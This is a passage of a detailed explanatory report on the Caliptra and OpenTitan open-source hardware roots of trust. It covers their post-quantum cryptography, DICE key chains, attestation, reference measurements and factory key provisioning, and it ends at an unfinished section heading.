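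### What each version added

| Version | Published | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Specification in March 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation, and optional hash-based signatures on Caliptra's firmware |
| 1.1 | Between 1.0 and 2.0 | Bug fixes, faster signature checks and a command that lets the SoC check hash-based signatures |
| 2.0 | Specification in July 2025 | Subsystem mode, streaming boot and ML-DSA signatures |
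| 2.1 | RTL in October 2025 | ML-KEM key exchange, the SHA-3 hash function and L.O.C.K. key management for drives |

Much of the new hardware is there to protect against attacks by quantum computers. With a large enough quantum computer, an attacker could calculate a private elliptic-curve key from the public one and then forge a chip's signatures. No such machine exists yet, but servers stay in use for years and nobody can patch their ROM, so the designers had to act early.

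Version 1.0 used LMS, a hash-based signature scheme, to protect its firmware. The security of LMS depends only on the hash function, but each signature uses up part of the key. Caliptra's settings allow 32,768 signatures per key, and a vendor can have 32 keys. That is plenty for firmware releases, but LMS would be a poor fit for attestation because a chip may have to answer challenges for as long as it runs.

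ML-DSA has no such limit. Version 2.0 added Adams Bridge, a dedicated ML-DSA accelerator, and Caliptra now derives an ML-DSA key alongside the elliptic-curve key at each stage of the boot. A forger would have to break both algorithms to deceive a verifier that checks both. ML-DSA public keys and signatures are much larger, though, at 2,592 and 4,627 bytes in the variant Caliptra uses, compared with 96 bytes each for the elliptic curve.

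The private key is even larger and would not fit in one of the key vault's 64-byte slots. Caliptra stores a 32-byte seed instead, and Adams Bridge regenerates the key from the seed whenever it has to sign.

Version 2.1 contains Adams Bridge 2.0, which also handles ML-KEM. Two parties use ML-KEM to agree on an encryption key. It protects against an attacker who records encrypted traffic today to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. ML-DSA and ML-KEM both spend much of their time hashing and multiplying polynomials with 256 coefficients, so it makes sense to put them in one accelerator. ML-DSA works modulo 8,380,417 and ML-KEM modulo 3,329, so the accelerator has to support both moduli. Adams Bridge also includes countermeasures against side-channel attacks, which researchers have since tested.

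### L.O.C.K. and storage drives

The other large addition in version 2.1 is L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management), which moves the handling of self-encrypting drives' keys into Caliptra's hardware. These drives encrypt everything they store with a media encryption key. Anyone who obtains that key can read the drive, so a flaw in the firmware that handles it can expose all the data. CHIPS Alliance (2025) names Microsoft, Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm as the developers of L.O.C.K.

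To unlock a drive, Caliptra's AES accelerator decrypts the media encryption key into a reserved slot in the key vault. A transfer circuit then copies the key to the drive's encryption engine. The chip's designers choose the destination address, and the hardware locks it at boot. Firmware starts both operations but cannot read the decrypted key, copy it to another slot or send it elsewhere.

L.O.C.K. arranges keys in layers, so destroying a key in an upper layer makes everything below it unreadable. This erases a drive much faster than overwriting it. The drive can also sign evidence of the erasure, which helps a cloud provider that wants to reuse or resell the drive rather than shred it.

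If attackers take over Caliptra's runtime firmware, they can create a new media encryption key, but this does not reveal data that the drive encrypted under an earlier one. However, CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the runtime briefly handles a copy of the key with only one layer of encryption left. Malicious firmware that obtained this copy could have the hardware decrypt it and unlock the drive without the user's access keys, so the firmware must erase the copy immediately after use. Caliptra's protection ends where the key reaches the drive's encryption engine, and the drive's maker is responsible for what happens there.

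### Why chipmakers should not change the code

CHIPS Alliance wants chipmakers to leave the code unmodified partly because the project tests and reviews specific releases. Each release has a version label, and the project publishes test programs, results and coverage reports alongside the code. A chipmaker that alters the circuit can no longer cite those results, because they describe a different design. Bryankel adds that a common implementation lets companies concentrate their security work on one design.

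The Apache 2.0 license nevertheless allows anyone to modify the code, so the project relies on its trademark instead. To comply with the trademark rules for the subsystem, a chipmaker must not change Caliptra's core, the control unit and its interface, the fuse controller, the lifecycle controller or the streaming-boot interface. It may add its own clock circuits, mailboxes and firewalls around them, and decide what each debug level unlocks in the rest of the chip. It also has to supply parts that depend on the factory, including the memories, the fuses and the physical noise source for random numbers.

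Under the rule, a company outside the founding group that needs a change to the core has to either persuade the committee and wait for a release, or give up the Caliptra name.

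## How did OpenTitan get from a published design to chips on sale?

OpenTitan includes most of what Caliptra leaves to the surrounding chip. Its first design is a complete security chip that a computer maker can solder onto a board, with its own processor, memory and external connections. Google, lowRISC and their partners started the project in 2018 and announced it in November 2019, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

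According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company began shipping devices with other companies' root-of-trust chips in 2009, but the makers gave it little or no access to their source code. Off-the-shelf chips were also becoming a poor fit in size, functions and cost, and by 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own design. It went on to use its own Titan chips in phones, Chromebooks and servers. Dom Rizzo, then at Google, began working on an open design around 2015, according to The Stack's *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark*. He now runs zeroRISC, which sells security services for open chips.

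The project's host, lowRISC, began at the University of Cambridge in 2014 and employs about 30 people in five countries, according to the university. It maintains the code and tests, runs the governing board and technical committee, and manages the legal agreements that protect users against intellectual-property claims. The other partners have included the chipmakers Nuvoton and Winbond, the drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, the security company G+D, the university ETH Zurich, and the server-processor designer Rivos.

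### Inside Earl Grey

Earl Grey, the standalone chip, runs its software on Ibex, a small 32-bit RISC-V core that came from ETH Zurich. An attacker with physical access to the chip might use a laser or a voltage pulse to make the core skip a signature check. OpenTitan's datasheet lists several defenses. Two copies of Ibex run the same instructions in lockstep, and the hardware compares their results to detect a fault in one copy. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions to make its power use harder to interpret, and can make an operation take the same time regardless of the data.

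Public-key cryptography needs arithmetic on numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long, which is slow on a 32-bit core. A second processor, the OpenTitan Big Number accelerator (OTBN), does this arithmetic for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. OTBN is programmable, so developers can add an algorithm without new hardware as long as the program and its data fit in OTBN's memory. AES encryption and hashing have their own accelerators.

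The key manager derives the chip's keys with DICE and, as in Caliptra, can pass them to the AES accelerator without exposing them to software.

Other parts of the chip report suspicious events, such as a lockstep mismatch, to the alert handler. The handler can give the software a chance to respond and, if it doesn't, wipe secrets or reset the chip. The life-cycle controller controls which functions are available at each stage of the chip's life, and the chip records its current stage in fuses. A factory needs test and debug access to a new chip, but the same access would let an attacker read secrets from a finished one.

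### From ROM to the owner's code

According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, all code that runs on the chip must carry a signature from one of two parties. The silicon creator is the company that set the chip up at manufacture, and the silicon owner is the company that controls it now. The boot has three steps:

1. The ROM does a minimum of setup and checks the signature on the next stage, ROM_EXT, with public keys that nobody can change after manufacture.
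2. ROM_EXT, short for ROM extension, is in flash memory, so the silicon creator can issue new versions. It checks the first piece of the owner's code and, as OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT* describes, locks access to the device's critical assets before handing over.
3. The owner's code takes control. In an example from Google's documentation it consists of a bootloader and a kernel, both with the owner's signature, but the owner can choose another arrangement.

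Because the owner cannot replace the first two stages, a company that takes over a used chip has to trust the silicon creator but not the previous owner.

The division also limits what an owner can repair. Mark Hayter, a founder of Rivos, argued to The Stack that users of an open chip can fix a bug themselves right away instead of waiting for the manufacturer, as users of a closed chip must. In Earl Grey, this is true only of the owner's code. A fix to ROM_EXT needs the silicon creator's signature, and a fix to the ROM needs new chips.

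Because the ROM can't be changed, the designers prepared it for attacks by quantum computers. Earl Grey can check its boot firmware with SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme like LMS, which Caliptra 1.0 uses. With LMS, the signer must track which parts of the key it has used, because reusing one could let an attacker forge a signature. SLH-DSA removes this requirement but has much larger signatures, which matters little for firmware that a chip checks once per boot.

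zeroRISC, in a release on Business Wire, dates this feature to the earliest chip samples, which came out before NIST standardized SLH-DSA in 2024. Rizzo credits the early start to zeroRISC's Jade Philipoom and her work with academic cryptographers such as Peter Schwabe of the Max Planck Institute.

Google calls OpenTitan the first commercially available open-source root of trust with post-quantum secure boot. Closed chips had similar protection earlier. Infineon announced a TPM with XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme, in 2022, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). OpenTitan uses another hash-based scheme, SLH-DSA, which protects only the boot, and Google plans post-quantum attestation for the second-generation chip.

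### Darjeeling, the block for larger chips

Darjeeling adapts the same components for use inside a processor or accelerator. lowRISC and zeroRISC announced an early release in November 2023, about six months after Earl Grey's tape-out, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Announces First Public Secure Execution Environment for Integrated* (2023). Ciani, Parisi and colleagues still described Darjeeling as announced but not fully implemented in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (August 2024), and adapted Earl Grey for their research chip instead.

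Building the root of trust into a larger chip changes how it stores its code. Earl Grey keeps ROM_EXT in on-chip flash memory, which the most advanced manufacturing processes may not offer. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes a second section of ROM that chipmakers can correct through fuses. The original ROM stays unchanged, but the chip uses replacement code from the fuses wherever it exists. A factory could add patches before shipping, and a product that can set its own fuses could also receive them later.

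Rivos built Darjeeling into its server processors. Hayter said the company had "tweaked" the design to fit on its die. In a product made from several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, each chiplet can contain its own OpenTitan block, and the blocks can authenticate one another. In October 2025 Rivos reported that it had securely provisioned the block during chip production, writing the secrets and settings into real chips.

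Darjeeling does a job similar to Caliptra's, and the two designs share parts, as lowRISC (2026) confirms in general terms. In Caliptra's source code, the AES accelerator, the circuits that process random numbers, and the fuse and life-cycle controllers that subsystem mode adds all come from OpenTitan, but the processor and key vault do not. Sharing saves design and testing work, but a flaw in a shared part could affect both projects.

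### From the first line of code to a Chromebook

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Google, lowRISC and partners start the project. |
| November 2019 | They announce it publicly. |
| June 2023 | They freeze Earl Grey's RTL for the first tape-out. |
| February 2024 | They announce working, validated chips. |
| February 2025 | Google announces that Nuvoton has begun production. |
| October 2025 | Rivos reports provisioning a Darjeeling-based chip. |
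| March 2026 | Google announces that Chromebooks with Earl Grey are on sale. |

The partners announced "commercial availability" in February 2024, two years before Google reported a finished product. At that point, the term meant early access to the chip through Nuvoton and Winbond, according to Design & Reuse. A year later, Google expected the chip in Chromebooks by the end of 2025 and in its data centers shortly afterwards, but both dates slipped.

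It is unclear whether OpenTitan has been deployed in the data centers yet. In March 2026, Google said work to get the chip running there was underway and expected to deploy it later that year. As of late November, lowRISC's *Newsroom* listed no announcement of the deployment, and Google does not appear to have made one.

Some statements from the partners suggest that OpenTitan chips are already in Google's data centers. lowRISC's home page described OpenTitan as "In production for Google Chromebooks and datacentres" when its newest news item was from January 2026, so the claim probably predates Google's more cautious one. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German laboratory that tested the chip with Google and lowRISC, describes the chip as "soon in Google data centers" in one passage and as already in servers in another. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated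 in January 2025, names Google's own Titan as the root of trust in the company's servers and network equipment. Google may have installed some OpenTitan chips without announcing it, but there is no good evidence of a completed rollout.

### What took seven years, and who paid?

The design took most of the time, about five years from the start of the project to the RTL freeze. The partners then took eight months to get validated chips, a year to start production and another year to get the chip into laptops.

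They wrote the design from scratch instead of open-sourcing an existing chip. By February 2025 the project had 1.5 million lines of code, a third of which described hardware. The partners also had to work out how to test an open security chip to commercial standards, which nobody had done before. The first chips worked but did not go straight into production. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project*, an updated version of Earl Grey would follow, with further development and test coverage. A company designing its first security chip in private would probably have faced much of the same work.

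Business Weekly's *Adopting secure hardware now easier, faster and more affordable, lowRISC reveals* (2026) says a small group of member organizations contributed money and engineers, but does not give amounts. Members also fund the servers, test systems and boards the project needs. Committed partners help steer it as board members. In January 2026 lowRISC introduced cheaper silver and bronze memberships to attract start-ups, universities and non-profits. Companies can use the published code for free, so the project depends on enough of them finding the members' private documents and advice worth the fee.

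### The second generation

In July 2026 the project published plans for a successor, Earl Grey 2. The main addition is support for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithms that Caliptra also uses. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), the partners left these algorithms out of the first chip because some of the standards were not final until August 2024.

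OTBN is programmable, but it is too small to run hardened versions of the new algorithms. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Transition to Side-Channel Resilient Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that OTBN's data memory has to grow from 4 to 32 KiB to hold the largest variables in ML-DSA signing with side-channel protection. OTBN will also get new instructions and a direct connection to the hashing hardware.

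Earl Grey 2 will optionally support CHERI, a technique that attaches limits to each pointer, a value that refers to a place in memory. If a bug makes a program read or write outside those limits, the hardware blocks the access. lowRISC is adding this because attackers now use AI to find software vulnerabilities, more than half of which are memory errors. Owners with certified software for the first chip can leave CHERI off and keep their code unchanged.

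The new chip will use a different manufacturing process, which should keep it about the same size despite the additions. As part of this change, the designers are replacing flash with resistive RAM, which stores data as changes in electrical resistance. OpenTitan plans for most of the new components to mature in 2027 but calls its roadmap dates "proposals, not commitments." lowRISC expects design work on the complete chip to continue through the first half of 2027. The first Earl Grey took nearly three years to go from RTL freeze to a Chromebook. At that pace, the new chip would reach buyers around 2030, although the partners may be faster now that they have experience.

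A third design, Peppermint, is for wearables and other small devices. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) includes a supporting quote from the head of hardware at Sesame AI, which is developing smart glasses. lowRISC plans to finish Peppermint's software and testing in the first half of 2027.

### Can a buyer choose another maker?

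Google promised that customers can buy an OpenTitan chip or have one made, but this is still largely theoretical. Nuvoton is still the only producer of Earl Grey, and companies other than Google cannot simply order the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* states that the existing chips "are not open-market parts." Nuvoton's Ran Klier told The Stack in 2025 that selling to a wider market would take much more work on services and support, and that Nuvoton considered this a long-term product.

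None of the other candidates is a real alternative yet:

- **Winbond** took part in the early-access program in 2024, but Google names only Nuvoton as a producer. Nuvoton is also a former division of Winbond, so the two would not be an obvious choice for a buyer who wants independent suppliers.
- **Rivos** has OpenTitan silicon, but only as part of its own processors. In October 2025 Meta agreed to buy Rivos to strengthen its in-house chip development, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025). Meta may keep the processors for its own data centers.
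- **Realtek**, a Taiwanese maker of network and multimedia chips, joined the project in June 2026. It aims to develop standalone root-of-trust chips, according to lowRISC's *Realtek Joins OpenTitan Coalition to Develop Discrete Hardware Root of Trust Devices* (2026). This is the clearest sign of a second maker, but Realtek has not announced a product or a date.

A new maker can start from the published code without asking permission. It can simulate the design on an ordinary computer or load it into an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic, to develop software. To manufacture a chip, it also needs parts that the project cannot publish because they belong to chipmakers and factories. lowRISC lists analog circuits such as the physical source of randomness and the tamper sensors, the factory's own memories and power circuits, and vendor-specific software. If customers want the finished chip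 certified, a security laboratory must then evaluate it.

Ciani and colleagues adapted Earl Grey to a 22-nanometer process from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. The digital logic transferred well and took up 1.7 square millimeters. Flash, fuses and the circuit that supplies randomness were harder because researchers often cannot get them for a given process, so the team added ways to boot without them. That is good enough for a research prototype, but a commercial root of trust has to store secrets and settings permanently, so its maker would have to license or develop these parts. lowRISC sells help with moving the design to other factories and with certification.

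A company of Google's size may find these costs acceptable. If Nuvoton raised its prices or stopped production, Google could take the design to another manufacturer, which it could not have done with the closed chips it bought in 2009. A small company has the same legal right but would probably have to wait for someone else to bring a chip to market.

A second maker's chip might not be interchangeable with Nuvoton's. The ROM contains the silicon creator's public keys, so a chip with different keys would reject the existing ROM_EXT until someone signed it again. As heise online points out, whoever owns the root certificate controls the chain of trust, even on an open chip. A buyer who changed suppliers might therefore have to trust a new silicon creator.

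## How does a chip prove its identity and the firmware it started?

Caliptra and OpenTitan both use the Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which makes a chip's keys depend on its firmware. The chip permanently stores one secret. Each time it starts, it computes its keys from that secret and the hashes of the firmware it is about to run. The keys stay the same until the firmware changes, so the chip does not have to store them. The group wrote the standard for devices without access to a TPM, but the method needs so little hardware that it also suits a block inside a large processor.

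### From one secret to a chain of keys

The stored secret is the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random number that is different in every chip. Only the DICE code, usually part of the ROM, can read it. After a reset, this code hashes the first piece of firmware and combines the hash with the UDS to make a new secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the formula, in slightly different notation, as

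CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

where H is a hash function and HMAC(k, m) is a keyed hash of the message m with the key k. The function is one-way, so someone who knows both the CDI and the firmware's hash still cannot work out the UDS. The standard also allows a plain hash of the UDS followed by H(firmware). With the same hash function, however, that gives only about half as many bits of security as HMAC.

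Each later stage repeats the step, using its own CDI in place of the UDS. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed set of rules with which OpenTitan's scheme is compatible, expresses this as a general rule. Simplified, it is

CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), H(inputs for stage n+1))

CDI(n) is the running stage's secret, and CDI(n+1) is the secret that stage passes to the next one. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into another and can be built from HMAC operations. The inputs are the next stage's code and settings, the authority that approved the code, the device's mode (for example normal or debug) and an optional hidden value.

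The chip also generates a private and a public key from each CDI. The current stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and measurements, so each step of the boot adds one certificate to a chain.

If an attacker replaces the second stage with malware, the first stage hashes the malware before running it. The malware therefore receives a CDI unrelated to the genuine one, and its signatures will not match the genuine second stage's certificate.

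This works only if the first stage erases its own secret before handing over control. Otherwise the malware could read that secret, look up the often public hash of the genuine firmware, and compute the genuine firmware's CDI. The standard also requires the chip to block all access to the UDS until the next reset. A designer can do this with memory that permits only one read, or with a circuit that allows reads only while the processor is executing DICE code.

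If a bug leaks a CDI anyway, an attacker can impersonate that version of the firmware on that chip. Updating the leaking firmware solves the problem because the corrected code gets a new CDI. But in the simplest form of DICE, the chip's long-term identity key comes from the first firmware's CDI, so updating that firmware also invalidates the manufacturer's certificate. Caliptra avoids this by deriving its long-term identity before it measures any firmware.

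### Caliptra's four identities

Caliptra's ROM derives three secrets in turn, and the first mutable code derives a fourth. Leaving out some details, CHIPS Alliance specifies them like this:

```
IDevID secret    = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")
LDevID secret    = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID secret, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)
FMC alias secret = KDF(LDevID secret, "alias_fmc_cdi", register 0)
RT alias secret  = KDF(FMC alias secret, runtime measurements)
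```

FMC stands for first mutable code and RT for runtime. The words in quotation marks are fixed labels, which ensure that two secrets made from the same source for different purposes are never the same. The UDS is 512 bits long in version 2.x, up from 384 bits in 1.1.

**IDevID**, the initial device identity, depends only on the UDS and lasts for the life of the chip. The vendor certifies its public key during manufacturing. On a normal boot, the ROM uses the IDevID private key only to sign the LDevID certificate, then erases the key.

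**LDevID**, the local device identity, also depends on field entropy, a random value of up to 32 bytes that the chip's owner can write into two sets of fuses. Once the owner has added field entropy and reset the chip, it has a new LDevID that someone who copied the UDS before delivery cannot compute. The owner records the new public key and from then on accepts only that key from that chip.

Registration is the weak point. The IDevID key signs the new LDevID certificate, but a thief with the UDS can produce an equally valid signature for a forged key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on that signature alone. An owner could, for example, read the key over a cable connected directly to the new chip. Field entropy also does not help if an attacker reads the fuses later, for instance while the chip is away for repair. Field entropy is optional, and without it LDevID is only as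 secure as IDevID.

**The FMC alias key** identifies the chip together with its first mutable code. Register 0 contains the hash of that code, the keys that the vendor and owner used to sign it, the firmware's security version number, and whether debugging is enabled. A chip in debug mode therefore has a different FMC alias key even if its code is unchanged. The LDevID key signs the FMC alias key's certificate.

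**The runtime alias key** also depends on the measurements of the runtime firmware. The FMC alias key signs the runtime alias key's certificate, and the runtime firmware uses its alias key to certify further keys for other parts of the chip.

Version 2.x builds this chain twice, with separate certificates for the elliptic-curve and ML-DSA keys. Each type of key signs only certificates for keys of the same type, so a verifier must require both chains. If it accepts either chain alone, an attacker with a quantum computer can present a forged elliptic-curve chain.

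### How OpenTitan differs

OpenTitan does its derivations in a circuit called the key manager. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chain of keys for attestation has three steps:

```
Creator root key       = KDF(root key, hardware secret, ROM hash,
                             device state, device ID, fuse settings hash)
Owner intermediate key = KDF(creator root key, creator seed, ROM_EXT hash)
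Owner key              = KDF(owner intermediate key, owner seed,
                             hash of owner's firmware and settings)
```

The root key is the per-chip secret from the factory. The hardware secret is built into the circuit, so all chips of the same revision share it. The two seeds are also secrets, stored in flash memory. KDF is usually KMAC, a keyed hash from the SHA-3 family, though OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* also describes a newer option that runs on the OTBN coprocessor.

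Each step has a certificate, which OpenTitan labels UDS, CDI_0 and CDI_1. Its documentation uses these labels inconsistently. *Device Attestation* describes a shorter chain in which CDI_0 is the owner's identity. The source code documented in *Software APIs* uses CDI_0 for ROM_EXT, which matches the longer chain.

| | Caliptra 2.x | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| First identity depends on | The UDS | The root key, the ROM, the fuse settings and the device's state |
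| Owner's secret | Fuses, with room for two 16-byte values | Flash, with a new value at each change of owner |
| Effect of a firmware update on the owner-level identity | LDevID stays the same | The owner identity changes |
| Attestation signatures | ECDSA P-384 and ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA P-256 |

OpenTitan uses a hash of its ROM to derive its keys, so two chips with different ROMs cannot have the same keys, even if they hold the same secrets. Caliptra leaves its ROM out of the derivation, so a verifier has to rely on the vendor to know which ROM a chip contains. The standard permits this because it does not require a chip to measure the DICE code.

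Where the owner's secret is stored matters most when a chip changes hands. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, ROM_EXT generates a new random secret for each new owner. Caliptra stores the secret in fuses that can only be set once, so a second-hand buyer may find both slots for it already used. The chip would still work, but the buyer could not give it a new LDevID.

Both designs also need keys for encrypting stored data, and these keys should survive firmware updates. If they depended on the firmware's hash, every update would make the old data unreadable. OpenTitan derives them in a parallel chain that replaces the firmware hashes with values that stay the same across approved updates.

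Caliptra uses a ladder of keys based on the firmware's security version number. Each version's key is a one-way function of the next version's key, so firmware at version 5 can compute the keys for earlier versions and read their data. If an attacker reinstalls version 4 to exploit an old bug, that firmware cannot compute the key for data encrypted under version 5.

### Checking a signed report

Suppose a cloud operator wants to check a network card that contains Caliptra before giving it an encryption key. Following an example from CHIPS Alliance, the exchange goes like this:

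1. The verifier sends the card a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The card returns its certificates, a log of the Caliptra firmware it has run since power-on, and a signature over the nonce. The signature comes from a leaf key, the last in the chain, which Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment derives for the card's firmware.
3. The verifier decides whether it trusts the LDevID key. It can follow the certificates back to the vendor or look the key up in the operator's own records.
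4. It uses the LDevID key to check the FMC alias certificate, then compares the hashes in that certificate with reference values, a list of hashes it expects.
5. It checks the runtime alias certificate and the runtime's hash in the same way.
6. It reads the leaf certificate, which lists measurements of the card's other firmware. The certificate also contains the cumulative record of Caliptra's runtime versions, which the verifier compares with the log.
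7. It uses the leaf key to check the signature over the nonce. A valid signature shows that the response is new and not a recording.

The verifier must check the chain from the top down because each certificate is only as reliable as the code that signed it. A malicious runtime could put false measurements in the leaf certificate, but it could not change its own hash in the runtime alias certificate, because the first mutable code signed that certificate before the runtime started.

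One of the values in step 4 needs extra work because no vendor can publish an expected value that fits every card. The FMC alias certificate combines several settings, including the debug state and the hash of the owner's public key, into a single hash, so the expected value is different for each owner.

#### One changed byte

Now suppose an attacker changes one byte of the runtime. Normally the ROM would not start it, because the runtime's hash would no longer match the signed package. But suppose the attacker has also obtained valid signatures for the altered version, perhaps with insiders' help.

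The altered runtime has a different 384-bit hash, so the first mutable code derives a different secret and alias key for it and puts the new hash in the certificate. All the certificates are valid because nothing higher in the chain has changed, and the signature over the nonce is valid too. The verifier rejects the card only because the new hash is not on its list.

Sending the genuine runtime's old certificates, which are not secret, would not help the attacker. The card would also have to sign the new nonce with the old leaf key, which the altered runtime cannot derive.

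#### An honest update

Next, suppose the vendor fixes a bug and the card installs the new runtime. The hash, the secret, the alias key and the certificate all change again. As in the attack, the verifier receives a valid chain, a valid signature and an unfamiliar hash. It can distinguish the update from an attack only by checking the hash against the list of expected hashes.

The operator has to add the new firmware's hash to the list before installing the update, or the verifier will reject correctly updated cards. The operator also has to remove the old hash after the update, or cards still running the firmware with the known bug will pass. Anyone who can add a hash to the list can get malicious firmware accepted without breaking any cryptography.

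### Where do the expected hashes come from?

Reference values usually come from the company that made the firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the company publishes them alongside the firmware images for its ConnectX-7 network cards, leaving out measurements that do not affect security. The files use CoRIM, a draft internet standard that supports signed lists, so a verifier can check that nobody has altered a signed list since it left the vendor.

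A signature on the list does not help if the vendor is dishonest or someone has broken into its systems. The vendor could publish clean source code, ship firmware with a back door and list the hash of the shipped version, and every check would succeed.

Reproducible builds let an outsider compute the expected hash from the source code without relying on the vendor's list. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name, or because people use slightly different versions of the tools.

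Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* shows how a project can test whether its source code produces identical firmware each time it is built. The tests build each image of coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's start-up firmware, twice under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Both builds use the same compiler, so the tests would not catch a compiler that adds a back door to everything it builds.

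Caliptra's firmware format would make such a check fairly easy. Each package contains the hashes of its two programs and identifies the exact version of the source code used to build each one. An outsider could compile that version, hash the results, and compare the hashes with those in the package and in a chip's certificates. The signatures are in a separate part of the package, so the outsider would not need the signing keys. If chipmakers use the firmware unmodified, as CHIPS Alliance intends, one successful rebuild could serve the verifiers of many companies' chips.

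It is unclear whether such a rebuild would match. Caliptra's ROM specification does not guarantee reproducible builds, and neither do OpenTitan's documents on identity and attestation. The source identifier helps a reviewer, but without a matching rebuild the reviewer has to trust the builder about which code went in. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Cerberus, because they cannot build the finished firmware from Microsoft's 2020 release.

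Even with reproducible builds, the outsider could check only the open code. The leaf certificate in the network card example also covers the card's other firmware, which is usually closed, so the operator would still need the vendor's list for that firmware. The owner of an OpenTitan chip doesn't need a list for its own code, because it can build that code and compute the hash itself. For ROM_EXT, it needs either the silicon creator's list or a successful rebuild.

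### Could the DICE code itself be wrong?

A bug in the code that derives the keys could leak the UDS or put the wrong hash in a certificate. The manufacturer cannot patch the ROM, and if it corrects the first firmware stage of simple DICE devices, it may have to recall them to give them new certificates.

Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, therefore wrote an implementation called DICE* and proved mathematically that it meets its specification. It covers the DICE code and the first firmware stage, including the part that creates certificates. They proved that:

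- the code derives the right keys and certificates;
- it has no memory errors such as buffer overflows;
- the UDS and other secrets do not flow directly into its outputs;
- its sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on the secrets, so an attacker cannot learn them by measuring its timing or its use of the processor's cache.

The code is written in Low*, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program before the program is compiled to C. On an ordinary microcontroller, it was about as small and fast as an unverified version written by hand.

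The proofs by Tao and colleagues rely on the correctness of the proof checker, the tool that converts the program to C, and the small amount of code that controls each chip's own hardware. Users must also trust the C compiler unless they choose a verified one. The proofs do not cover fault attacks or leaks during manufacturing. They apply only to DICE*, so they do not cover Caliptra's ROM, which is a separate program written in Rust.

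### What a valid report leaves open

A matching hash shows which code started, but not what happened to it afterwards. Suppose the network card starts the genuine runtime, and an attacker then takes control of the runtime through an undiscovered bug. The hash dates from before the attack, so it still matches. The attacker's code can have Caliptra sign with the genuine runtime's keys, and the verifier will accept the result. If someone later discovers the bug, the operator can remove that version from its list, but the old reports do not show which cards an attacker took over.

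A valid report also can't show whether someone has copied the unique device secret (UDS) and is signing reports on another machine. With Caliptra, field entropy stops the thief only if the owner added it and registered the right key. With OpenTitan, the thief would need the hardware secret and the seeds as well as the root key.

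## Who puts the first keys into the chip, and who vouches for them?

The easiest time to copy a chip's UDS is during manufacture. Several companies may handle a chip before it has an identity. A foundry makes the wafers and may run the first electrical tests. An outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) packages the chips and tests them again. Someone, usually the chipmaker, then certifies the chips' keys. OpenTitan calls these companies collectively the "silicon creator", so a buyer who trusts the silicon creator may be trusting three or four firms.

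The Caliptra specification leaves the security of key provisioning out of scope. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives advice for chips in subsystem mode, but chipmakers don't have to follow it to use the Caliptra name. Its disclaimer reads, "Nothing in this document is a requirement for Caliptra Trademark compliance." The guide also doesn't cover how to secure the factory's own systems.

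### One chip's route through the factory

A new chip passes through a series of life-cycle states, which determine what test and debug equipment can access. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes a 48-byte counter in fuses that records the current state. The counter can only go up, so a chip cannot return to an earlier state.

| State | What happens | What debug equipment can reach |
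|---|---|---|
| Raw | The chip has blank fuses and cannot do anything useful. | Only the life-cycle controller |
| TestUnlocked | The tester looks for defects and writes the tokens (passwords) that later changes of state require. | Caliptra's processor, the control unit and the internal test circuits |
| TestLocked | The chip waits, for example on its way to another site. | Only the life-cycle controller |
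| Manuf | The chip receives its UDS seed, the hashes of the firmware-signing keys and its identity certificates. | The life-cycle controller and, if the chipmaker allows it, a port for the rest of the chip |
| Prod or ProdEnd | The chip goes into use. | Only the life-cycle controller, unless the holder of a debug-unlock key opens more |

The tester is an automated machine that connects to one chip after another. In the Manuf state, it works with the chip like this:

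1. The tester requests a UDS seed. Caliptra's ROM confirms that the chip is in the Manuf state, reads 64 bytes from the chip's random-number generator and passes them to the fuse controller. The tester waits for a status bit and then starts the process that burns the value into the fuses.
2. The tester asks Caliptra for a certificate signing request. The ROM derives the IDevID keys from the seed, puts the public key in the request and adds an HMAC to show where the request came from.
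3. The tester forwards the request to a hardware security module (HSM) on an isolated network. The HSM holds the private key of the vendor's certificate authority. It checks the HMAC and signs the certificate.
4. The tester can store the certificate elsewhere in the chip. It then moves the chip to Prod or ProdEnd.

The chip needs two certificates, one for its elliptic-curve key and one for its ML-DSA key. Verifiers use both, and Caliptra never reads them. CHIPS Alliance suggests saving space by storing only each certificate's signature on the chip and rebuilding the rest from a template. Both certificates expire on December 31, 9999, and the vendor cannot renew them. CHIPS Alliance also recommends that vendors run an online service where verifiers can check whether a certificate is still valid.

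### Copying a seed

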